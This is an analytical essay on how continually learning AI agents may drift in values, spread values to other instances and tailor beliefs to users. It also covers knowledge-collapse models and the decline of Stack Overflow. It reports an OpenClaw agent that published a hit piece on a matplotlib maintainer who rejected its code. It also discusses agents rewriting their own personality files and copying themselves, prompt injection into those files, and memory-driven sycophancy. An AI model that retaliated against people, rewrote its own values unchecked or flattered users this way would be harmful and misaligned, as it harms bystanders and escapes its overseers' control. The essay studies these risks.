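The second route starts with an agent whose values, such as being helpful and being honest, don't quite fit together, and it doesn't require a bad reward. Eventually the agent's work brings those values into conflict. Suppose a supplier asks the restaurateur's assistant what a rival is charging. An honest answer would weaken the owner's position, so the assistant has to decide which value comes first. It chooses its owner's interests and saves that conclusion. The next month it applies the conclusion to a different conflict, and after a year this one rule may have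 replaced a dozen more careful judgements.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mostly about maximising welfare. The results can be admirable, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or monstrous, as when someone concludes that the way to end suffering is to end all life.

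*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that some developers want their models to reflect on their values. Anthropic's document describing Claude's values, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will examine them and come to hold them as its own. A conflict between values could prompt this reflection, and so could a change in how an agent understands the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity, and then argued that it made no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and later stopped believing in consciousness would similarly have to work out what to value.

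*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a competent agent will be able to question goals, because any large goal breaks down into smaller ones and the agent has to ask whether each of those is worth pursuing. This responds to a possible objection that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The post acknowledges that it is less clear whether the agent will question its most basic goals.

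Whatever an agent concludes about its goals matters more if it keeps learning, because its next session can start from that conclusion.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulates what agents do when they can rewrite their own descriptions. It placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a grid where water was scarce. Each agent had an original profile that nobody could change and a current profile that it could revise. Both listed the agent's values, goals and moral boundaries (things it would not do). When an agent had gathered enough important memories, the system showed it both profiles and some of those memories, and prompted it to say whether it had changed. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

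Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate set of shorter runs, the number of agents that revised their profiles fell from five to two to one as the system waited longer to ask for reflection, though each version ran only once.

This is fairly weak evidence for the second route. Asking an agent to compare two descriptions of itself suggests that it should find a difference, and Claude's training may incline it to write about honesty in any case. An agent can also revise its profile without changing its behaviour. In one run, an agent called Hale rewrote its identity five times and never completed a trade. Ng and colleagues make the same distinction and call their results preliminary.

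### Spreading from one instance to another

At present, instances of a chatbot mostly influence each other through people. The writer Adele Lopez has described chatbot characters that persuade users to start the same character in new chats and to share text that lets other people do so. Agents with a shared memory wouldn't need a person in between. One instance might write down a conclusion about how to treat suppliers. A second might act on it and record that it worked, which would make the conclusion look better supported to a third. Coding agents that work from the same instruction file can already influence each other this way on a small scale.

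Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that dangerous values would spread more readily than harmless ones. An instance that wants lasting influence has a reason to shape what future instances value, because it can get more of what it wants if they want it too, whereas an instance that only wants to finish the staff rota has no such reason. The values that spread would therefore tend to involve seeking influence. The argument depends on at least one instance already having such a value and being able to write to the shared memory unchecked. The first two routes could supply the value, since an agent might learn something bad on the job, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then pass it on.

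An agent could also copy itself. The pseudonymous writer Egg Syntax describes agents that copy the files defining their personality and start new agents from them. Notes are riskier than weights in this respect, because a few pages of text are much easier to copy than a large model.

OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, has most of the mechanisms needed for an instance's behaviour and values to change after release. Many people installed it in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and can use a model from any company. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), it stores each agent's memories on that computer, along with a file called SOUL.md that defines the agent's personality. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists who can change this file: the agent, the helper agents it creates, its owner, and outsiders who slip instructions into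 something the agent reads. OpenClaw agents can also set up new OpenClaw agents.

Many of them joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), agents that had installed the Moltbook add-on downloaded an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps posting. Whoever controlled that file could therefore change the behaviour of every connected agent within about half an hour. This is more like broadcasting than values passing from one agent to the next, but the agents also read each other's posts, and all of them could rewrite their own personality files.

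### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as a possible minor speed improvement, made in response to a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, a decision he saw as routine. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that, because AI tools had produced a flood of poor contributions, the project required the involvement of a person who understood each change.

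The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. The roughly 1,100-word post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. The agent later published an apology.

Shambaugh described his investigation on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's public activity showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. No one person keeps up that pace, so a program was probably doing the work. But somebody could still have told it beforehand to hit back at anyone who got in its way.

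Then the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and shared what they said was its personality file, which The Shamblog reproduces. The file began by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not stand down when right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak anything private. Nothing in it mentioned attacking people, and it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was.

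It is still unknown who wrote those lines. Some look human-written, with mistakes such as "Your a" and "ammendment", while others read more like AI text. The agent could have added lines itself, since the standard OpenClaw file encourages agents to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. But the file also told the agent to tell its user about any edits, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part. The agent's account did not settle the question: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

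The operator described supervising the agent with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and afterwards told the agent only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for another six days.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person posed as an AI. If the agent did write it without direction, he thinks the operator most likely wrote several of the combative lines, the agent added or changed some, and nobody paid much attention.

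If the operator wrote all of SOUL.md, the agent behaved as its owner had set it up to, and experience had changed it very little. If the agent wrote the combative lines, it had altered its own character through notes alone, and a stranger was harmed as a result. A dated record of every edit to the file would have largely settled which of these happened. Shambaugh asked for one, but none has appeared. The operator also said that they had switched the agent between models from several companies. If so, MJ Rathbun's character was mostly in a page of text, and no single company could have seen everything it did.

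### Reasons to expect less drift

Few AI safety researchers have given a view on the second route, and those who have are divided. In the small survey described earlier, eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven thought this reflection would cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to transform the economy. One respondent suggested that an agent with a single clear goal would have little reason to look for another.

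Developers also deliberately give their assistants a character by training them to keep to particular values and manners. If that character is strong enough, a year with a stingy owner may not change it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic and suggests that a company could repeat a little character training every day. That seems feasible for one shared model, but it would be much harder for billions of private adapters, each of which might need its own daily correction. The first attempts at repair have also been disappointing. When Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute-Zero model some extra safety training after its self-training, its safety score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before self-training. The extra training was light and the model was small, so a large company could probably do better.

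Another reason for optimism is that developers can limit how much an instance can change. The simplest way is to let it learn only through notes, which people can read and companies can scan for worrying changes. But notes produced some of the largest effects in these experiments, and instructions to treat them with caution only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its notes were for reference only, it refused 66.9 percent of harmful requests, up from 54.4 percent without that instruction but far below the original 99.4 percent.

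Removing the wrong notes may not help much either. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a written self-description that favoured caution, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The AI built up memories of users who praised speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the cautious description and left the memories in place. Another model scored the AI's answers to five risky tasks, such as what to do about a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change, and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the shift that remained was

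$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The experiment covered only five tasks and one family of models, so its evidence is limited. It also didn't test a version of the AI that built up memories while it still had the cautious description. The same impatient users might have made that version hasty too. In that case, the leftover haste would come mostly from the AI doing what its users had asked for, rather than from the temporary change of description. Either way, restoring one file while leaving the others unchanged did not restore the behaviour.

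If the weights have not changed, deleting all the notes would return the instance to the state its developer tested. The restaurateur could do this within a minute. The assistant would no longer invent rival quotes, but it would also know nothing about the fish supplier, the staff or the landlord. After a year of relying on it, many owners would probably put up with some bad behaviour to avoid losing that knowledge.

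## Shared beliefs: whether personal AIs pull people apart

Suppose the photographer and the restaurateur live in the same town, and the council wants to close the high street to cars. Each asks their assistant about the plan. They could learn different facts, for example if his assistant mentions that vans would have to deliver before seven in the morning and hers doesn't. They could learn the same facts but weigh them differently. Both assistants might report that a trial closure cut pollution and hurt some shops, but his starts with the shops and hers with the pollution. Or they could agree about all of it and not know it, because each got the answer alone.

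People have always had different facts and priorities. A less discussed problem is that even well-informed people can fail to act together if they don't know what the others know.

### What people need to know about each other

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people keep to customs such as driving on one side of the road. A public event can create common knowledge without anyone having to work through the endless series. For example, if a mayor announces a plan at a meeting, everyone there has reason to believe it and can see that everyone else has the same reason.

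In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe applied this to ceremonies and advertising. People who see an advert during the Super Bowl know that a huge number of others are seeing it too. That matters most for products people want only if others buy them, such as a new type of computer. If the company sent the same advert privately to the same number of people, they would learn as much about the computer but wouldn't know that the others had seen the advert.

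A small example shows what can go wrong. The photographer and the restaurateur are each deciding whether to help set up a street market. Helping pays 3 if the other person helps too and 0 if not. Staying out pays 2 either way. If $p$ is the chance that the other will help, then helping is worthwhile only when

$$3p \geq 2, \quad\text{so}\quad p \geq \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

When the local paper put the market on its front page, each person was 80 percent sure the other would help. Helping is worth 3 if both help and nothing if only one does, so it was worth 2.4 on average, more than the 2 each gets by staying out. Now each hears about the market from their own assistant. The information is just as good, but neither knows what the other has heard, so each is only 60 percent sure the other will help. Helping is now worth 1.8 on average, so both stay out and get 2 instead of 3, even though neither believes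 anything false about the market.

Larger groups are more fragile. If ten people must all help for the market to work, and each treats the other nine's choices as independent, then $p^9$ has to reach two-thirds. Each person would need to be about 96 percent sure that each of the others will help.

These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on them. A fall from 95 to 75 percent would change nothing. A fall to 60 percent would also change nothing if a successful market paid 4, because that would lower the threshold to one-half. Common knowledge can also help people do damage. Savers rush to withdraw their money when they expect others to do the same, so a town where nobody knew what the neighbours had heard might have fewer bank runs.

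### From tailored answers to divided beliefs

The argument that personal AIs would pull people apart needs four premises:

1. AIs tailor their answers to the user.
2. The tailoring reaches factual and political matters.
3. People rely on the answers.
4. Other sources that people have in common do not make up the loss.

If all four are true, people with different assistants will come to share fewer facts, priorities or expectations of each other. Researchers have tested the first three a good deal since 2025. The fourth depends mostly on older evidence about social media.

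### Memory makes many AIs more agreeable

An AI is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its user more than is warranted. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AIs become more sycophantic when they know the user. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at any fault on the storyteller's part.

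With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30 percent of the time. A memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's rate did not change significantly with a profile, but it rose 25 points with the full chat history. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either, so memory does not necessarily have this effect.

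Some of the increase had little to do with the individual student. Conversations with no personal content also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, and how well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profiles' contents.

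But assistants that agree with everyone can still divide people. If the restaurateur and his landlord quarrel and each asks their own assistant who was wrong, the assistants will give them opposite accounts.

Later work looks more closely at stored memory. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether an AI skews its answers towards a user's stored beliefs or traits when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains why this differs from agreeing with what a user has just said. An AI can apply an opinion the user gave months ago to a new task where it is outdated or irrelevant, and the user may not know that it shaped the answer.

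*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found a limit to the effect. In response to stories from the same Reddit forum, personalised answers gave more emotional support and hedged more, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of events.

### Politics and facts

The students in the experiment by Jain and colleagues also rated short explanations of ten political topics, which models wrote with and without the students' chat history. On average, the history did not make the explanations match the students' politics any better, but it did when the model had guessed those politics accurately. Very accurate guesses were associated with a rise in the match of a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. After two weeks of ordinary use, GPT 4.1 Mini could guess the politics of 71 percent of the students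 at least fairly accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 45 percent.

Models shift their answers more when told the user's politics outright. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, along with short biographies of imaginary users. For the eight models that gave enough usable answers, replies to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

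The wording of a question affected the answers even when no biography was included. The researchers asked the same question in the vocabulary of each political side, using "undocumented migrants" in one version, for example, and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change moved models with publicly available weights to the opposite side of an issue in 16.9 percent of cases, and closed commercial models in 4.2 percent. People who use different political vocabulary may therefore get different answers even from an AI that remembers nothing about them.

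A model's stance could change because it uses different facts or because it gives the same facts different weight. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for both in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items that contained evidence for the left and for the right. The share of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments was 9 percent when the models had no information about the user, 20 percent when they had only a description of the user's political type, and 28 percent when the user had expressed an opinion.

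Those last comments tended to look balanced even though their stance had shifted, so a user would find the tailoring hard to notice. Not every model shifted toward its user's stated opinions, and Kimi K2.5 leaned away from them. The percentages are approximate because other AIs did the judging, and their ratings of stance agreed only moderately with human ratings.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems, a scripted user revealed their politics through small talk, asked about a topic, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT sided with every user, while Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and hardly ever answered anyone else. Grok accommodated only conservatives. But on climate change and Nazism,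 five of the six systems kept to their positions whoever was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

All six systems accommodated users' views on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on politics were able to tailor their answers. Timoneda concludes that their restraint is a policy. Such policies can change without notice. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberals.

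The second premise therefore looks true for contested questions and mostly false for settled ones, at least in the products that people use. Personal AIs seem to threaten agreement about what matters more than agreement about facts. The omissions that Fu and colleagues counted are a partial exception, because two people can't agree on a fact that only one of them hears. All of this evidence comes from short exchanges or, at most, two weeks of chats. An assistant with a year of notes would more often have information about its owner's politics, and might have adopted more of the owner's views.

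### Whether people believe what their AI tells them

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots built on GPT 5.1. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a bot, and then rated them again.

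The bots' verdicts changed how much people trusted headlines, even when the verdicts were wrong. Trust rose by about one point when a bot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by about 0.8 when it correctly rejected a false one. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about one point.

When people could choose their bot in the second experiment, 88.8 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People seem to prefer an AI that shares their politics, though the preference was much weaker among conservatives in this sample. He and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity when they want a claim checked.

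Yet this sorting did little to divide people over the facts. A bot's politics made almost no difference to how far people followed it, except that a bot whose politics seemed far from theirs was less able to persuade them of true headlines that were also far from their views. Both bots were right 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the bot and the type of headline. The researchers had told both to consult an independent fact-checking site where possible. Without that common source, the same willingness to believe a bot could have divided people.

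Participants had to talk to a bot before they could continue, so the experiments show how people react to a fact check, not how often they would ask for one. The bots also didn't adapt to individual users. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares choosing a ready-made AI to buying a suit off the rack, and using an AI that adapts to its user to having a suit made to measure. Owners of personal agents could do both, by choosing an AI they find agreeable and then training it further through use.

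### The mixed record of the filter bubble

Everyone gets some of their beliefs from sources other than an AI. The restaurateur hears things from his suppliers and staff, and he and the photographer may read the same local paper. The fourth premise is that such sources won't be enough to keep people's beliefs from diverging. The closest precedent is the filter bubble. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011 to describe the separate worlds of information he feared personalised search results and social media feeds would create.

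Experiments on social media only partly support his fear. During the 2020 American election, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources in thousands of Facebook users' feeds by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The users saw more from the other side, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. On X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds for ten days, which shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). The two experiments suggest that hostile posts may do more harm than one-sided ones.

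Neither experiment can show what many years of personalised feeds have done. Assistants also differ from feeds because, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out, they write new text for one reader instead of selecting from posts that other people can also see. Feeds also show likes and comments, which give users some idea of what others think. That idea is often wrong, and Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that people whose feeds favour their own opinions overestimate how popular those opinions are. But a private answer from an AI doesn't show users how other people react. Personal AIs may therefore do less than hostile feeds to make people dislike each other, and more to weaken common knowledge.

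The effect of a personal AI depends largely on what it replaces. Someone who gives up a hostile feed for a polite assistant may move closer to their neighbours, but someone who gives up the local paper loses a source they shared with those neighbours, and the paper has one less reader to publish for. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not compare AIs with other media, and they say their results don't necessarily mean that AI leaves people in more one-sided surroundings than social media does.

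### Why AIs might bring beliefs together

The opposite prediction is that personal AIs will make people's beliefs more alike, because nearly all assistants run on a handful of models that give similar answers, even across companies. Each assistant may keep its own notes on things like haggling or camera bags, but those notes don't change what its model learned in training about vaccines or the moon landings.

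AIs can also talk people out of false beliefs. Timoneda cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. The AI closely tailored its arguments to the reasons each person gave, but it pushed everyone towards the same conclusion. If personal assistants mostly tailored in this way, the first premise would be true but the argument's conclusion would be false. The corrections from the two partisan bots are similar evidence, since they helped liberals and conservatives alike.

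AI may also reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes asking a chatbot about immigration while it played a typical member of the other party. A control group debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better. The conversations with the simulated opponent reduced animosity.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from political conversations with a chatbot that had its own party and position. The experiment also measured how much people thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with a given statement. This measure is closer to the street market problem than most of this research because it concerns what people believe about others' beliefs.

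All of these benefits depend on what the AI is trying to do. He and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 study, also by Costello and colleagues, in which AIs were as good at strengthening conspiracy beliefs as at weakening them. An assistant that had absorbed its owner's suspicions might argue for them just as skilfully. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that AI-assisted replies can soften exchanges between opponents but amplify the views of people who already agree. It predicts that the amplification will outweigh the softening, because most political discussion online is between people who already agree.

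Agreement on the facts also wouldn't restore common knowledge by itself. Two neighbours whose AIs have separately talked them out of a conspiracy theory don't know that about each other. They could work it out if both knew that their AIs give everyone the same answer. The restaurateur could then ask about the street market and infer what the photographer would hear, much as if the answer had been broadcast. Even slight tailoring spoils this inference, because he can't tell which parts of the answer were meant only for him.

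### Bounds on tailoring and standards for answers

Kirk and colleagues want AIs to adapt to individuals within bounds. They have good reason to keep some personalisation, because a single set of defaults for everyone would reflect some people's customs more than others'. For example, when asked what a wedding looks like, an early system called WebGPT put Western customs first. But they also list polarisation among the risks of personalisation, and recommend a hierarchy of limits based on how much harm each kind could do.

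One such limit, meant to protect shared beliefs, would let an AI adapt its language, examples and level of detail to each user but require it to keep its factual claims the same for everyone. Timoneda's results on climate change suggest that most companies can already do this when the facts are settled, but most political arguments are not about settled facts. Somebody would have to decide which claims count as settled, and the rule would not catch an answer that is accurate but leaves out much of what matters. It would also be hard to enforce on people who run freely available models on their own computers.

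*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, proposes broader standards for AIs that supply knowledge. Under these standards, an AI should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain the reasons for any debate. It should also provide a trail of evidence, say what would prove its conclusion wrong, and admit the limits of its knowledge. The paper also proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have checked. These could do for everyone's assistants what the fact-checking sites did for the two partisan bots.

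Marchal and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A user who just wants to explore the flat-Earth theory may find an AI that keeps adding context pedantic. People may ignore detailed explanations, or trust an AI too much simply because it offers an explanation. The reasons an AI gives can also differ from how it produced its answer. They warn about both silos and homogenisation, which can call for opposite remedies. For example, if every assistant used the same reference collection, people would have more in common, but anything left out of the collection would become harder to find.

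These standards could make each answer more reliable, but the restaurateur still wouldn't know what the photographer had heard. A simpler measure might help. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with one produced without any context, and could show users which memories it used. A company could also make the untailored answer available with one click. If everyone knew it was there, they would again have a shared answer to refer to.

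This would take extra computing power, and it would work only if people looked at the untailored answer. The company would also have to keep an unchanged model for everyone to compare against. That is simple while assistants learn through notes, but once each assistant had its own weights, it would mean running a second model. Even then, the untailored answer would depend on how each person worded the question. The restaurateur might ask why the council is banning cars from the high street, and the photographer might ask how it plans to give the street back to pedestrians.

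## The public stock of knowledge: whether private learning drains it

Whether or not an AI tailors its answer about the high street, it relies on documents people have made public, such as council minutes and studies of other towns. These belong to the public stock of knowledge, which is whatever anyone can find, check and build on. A firm's internal manual isn't part of it, and neither is a private chat with an AI, however accurate.

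Suppose the restaurateur's new oven shuts down whenever the dishwasher is running. Ten years ago he might have asked on a forum for caterers and waited two days for an electrician to reply. The next owner with the same problem would have found that reply by searching, and someone might have corrected it. Now his assistant works out the cause in two minutes from a photo of the fuse box, but the next owner who searches finds nothing. If everybody does this, each person gets a better answer, but the public record of how ovens fail stops growing and goes out of date as new ovens replace the old ones.

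### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease develops, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, is about one case. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has the other. The model also assumes that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

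The same effort to learn produces both context-specific and general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug to fix her own system also learns something that could help strangers with the same software. One person's contribution is too small to change the public stock noticeably, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to work. The AI in the model gives context-specific advice and adds nothing to general knowledge.

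The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is high when errors are small. Write $X$ for the precision of general knowledge, $Y$ for the precision of context-specific knowledge, and $P$ for the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough, so a person's expected payoff is

$$P(X)\,P(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = b + e + a.$$

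Here $e$ is effort, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the burden of effort rises, $b$ is what the person knows about their own case without trying, and $a$ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Better advice raises $Y$ without any effort from the person. Each extra bit of precision helps less than the one before, so people then gain less from effort and make less of it. A larger stock of general knowledge leads them to make more effort, because knowing the details of a case helps more often when the general picture is right.

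The public stock changes from one round of decisions to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + k e} + d,$$

where $k$ is how much public knowledge results from each unit of effort once people pool what they learn, and $d$ is how much the world changes between rounds. If effort falls, less new knowledge arrives to replace what has gone out of date.

A numerical example shows how people can gain at first and lose later. In this example, $\alpha = 2$, $b = 0.5$, $k = 10$ and $d = 0.1$, and an estimate is close enough if its normally distributed error is smaller than 1. These values are arbitrary, but the results follow from the equations.

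| Accuracy of the AI ($a$) | Successful decisions when the AI arrives | Successful decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 85% | 76% |
| 8 | 95% | 40% |

The moderately accurate AI leaves people permanently better off, even though the public stock shrinks. The very accurate AI helps them even more at first, but people then make almost no effort, and the chance that their general knowledge is good enough falls from 96 to 40 percent. For more than ten rounds, people with this AI still do better than people did without any AI, so they would have little reason to complain until much of the stock had gone.

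The public stock never vanishes in this example. Whether it can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, $1/(\alpha - 1)$, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. If the elasticity is above 4, so that a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third, the stock has a tipping point. Below it, people have so little general knowledge that effort brings little reward, so they contribute less and the stock shrinks to nothing. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point. Above a critical level of accuracy, the stock collapses whatever its initial size.

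Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that collapse therefore depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they probably won't stop learning just because an AI gives good answers. This is a fair criticism of headlines that called collapse inevitable, but a low elasticity removes only the tipping point. In the example above the elasticity is 1, and the very accurate AI still leaves people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even in such cases, under fairly mild assumptions, long-run welfare falls towards zero as the AI's accuracy keeps rising.

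### Making AI less accurate on purpose

In the model, the AI's advice has a best level of accuracy, and improving it beyond that level does harm. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the elasticity is high, a regulator could do best by first blocking the advice until people had rebuilt the public stock of knowledge, then permanently adding noise to the advice to keep its accuracy at the best level.

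The case for the first phase is weaker than it looks because the calculation counts only average welfare over an infinite future. Losses during a moratorium of any finite length don't affect that average, so the calculation ignores the harm to patients who would get worse treatment in those years. On the permanent cap, Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer wants to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to verify each other's compliance. They think limits could work within individual professions, some of which already restrict how people give advice.

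The other remedy in the model is to pool human knowledge better (a larger $k$). This raises welfare however accurate the AI is, and it encourages effort. It also raises the level of AI accuracy that society can tolerate before collapse, but only slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of people who share what they learn.

### Whether AIs could refill the stock

The model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi mention AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They also suggest that AI could help people publish more of what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report others can use. Less effort could then produce more public knowledge.

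Acemoglu and colleagues consider part of this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount $s$ to the stock in each round:

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + k e + s} + d.$$

The public stock of knowledge can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. AI is expected to contribute most where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs.

The long-run success rate depends heavily on how much AI contributes to the public stock. In the example, people added about 2.9 units in each round before AI arrived. If the very accurate AI added 0.5, about a sixth as much, the long-run success rate would be 84 percent instead of 40. Even 2 percent of what people used to add would keep success above its level without AI. With these numbers, the pessimistic result requires AI to contribute almost nothing. That is hard to believe in biology or mathematics,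 but easier to believe in oven repair, because somebody has to report which ovens broke and whether the repair lasted.

Other replies question how the model represents people. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who make a single choice about effort, and argues that overlapping generations and different tastes would change the results about stability. The objection has some force, since a minority who enjoy explaining things could keep a forum going after everyone else had left.

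The danger looks worse in Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, which argues that when AI makes existing knowledge easy to get, people have less reason to retrace the steps that produced it. If so, easy access to general knowledge might reduce effort, whereas in the model it increases effort.

Peterson's earlier theory, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, concerns the range of knowledge people use. Language models tend to produce answers near the centre of what they learned from. Because those answers are easy to get, people may stop looking for unusual ones, and the range can narrow further when people and AIs rely on earlier AI output. Billions of distinct AIs might ease this problem, since instances with different experiences could give more varied answers. But they would probably worsen the problem that Acemoglu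 and colleagues describe, because an AI that learns about its user gives better personal advice.

### What has happened to public knowledge sites

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, fell by 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) reports that this fall was relative to the site's counterparts in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available.

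The later fall was far larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's database. Users posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. They posted 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month.

AI can't explain all of the decline. Questions had already fallen by 39 percent between 2016 and 2022, and many newcomers found the moderators hostile. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike and policy changes in 2023 make the later figures harder to interpret. But questions fell by an average of about 8 percent a year in the earlier period, compared with about 57 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. AI is the most likely reason for most of the difference.

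A smaller site shows how easily the effects of AI can be confused with those of other causes. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for developers who work with that cryptocurrency, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that the crypto market also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and that an earlier slump had cut questions by 64 percent before ChatGPT existed.

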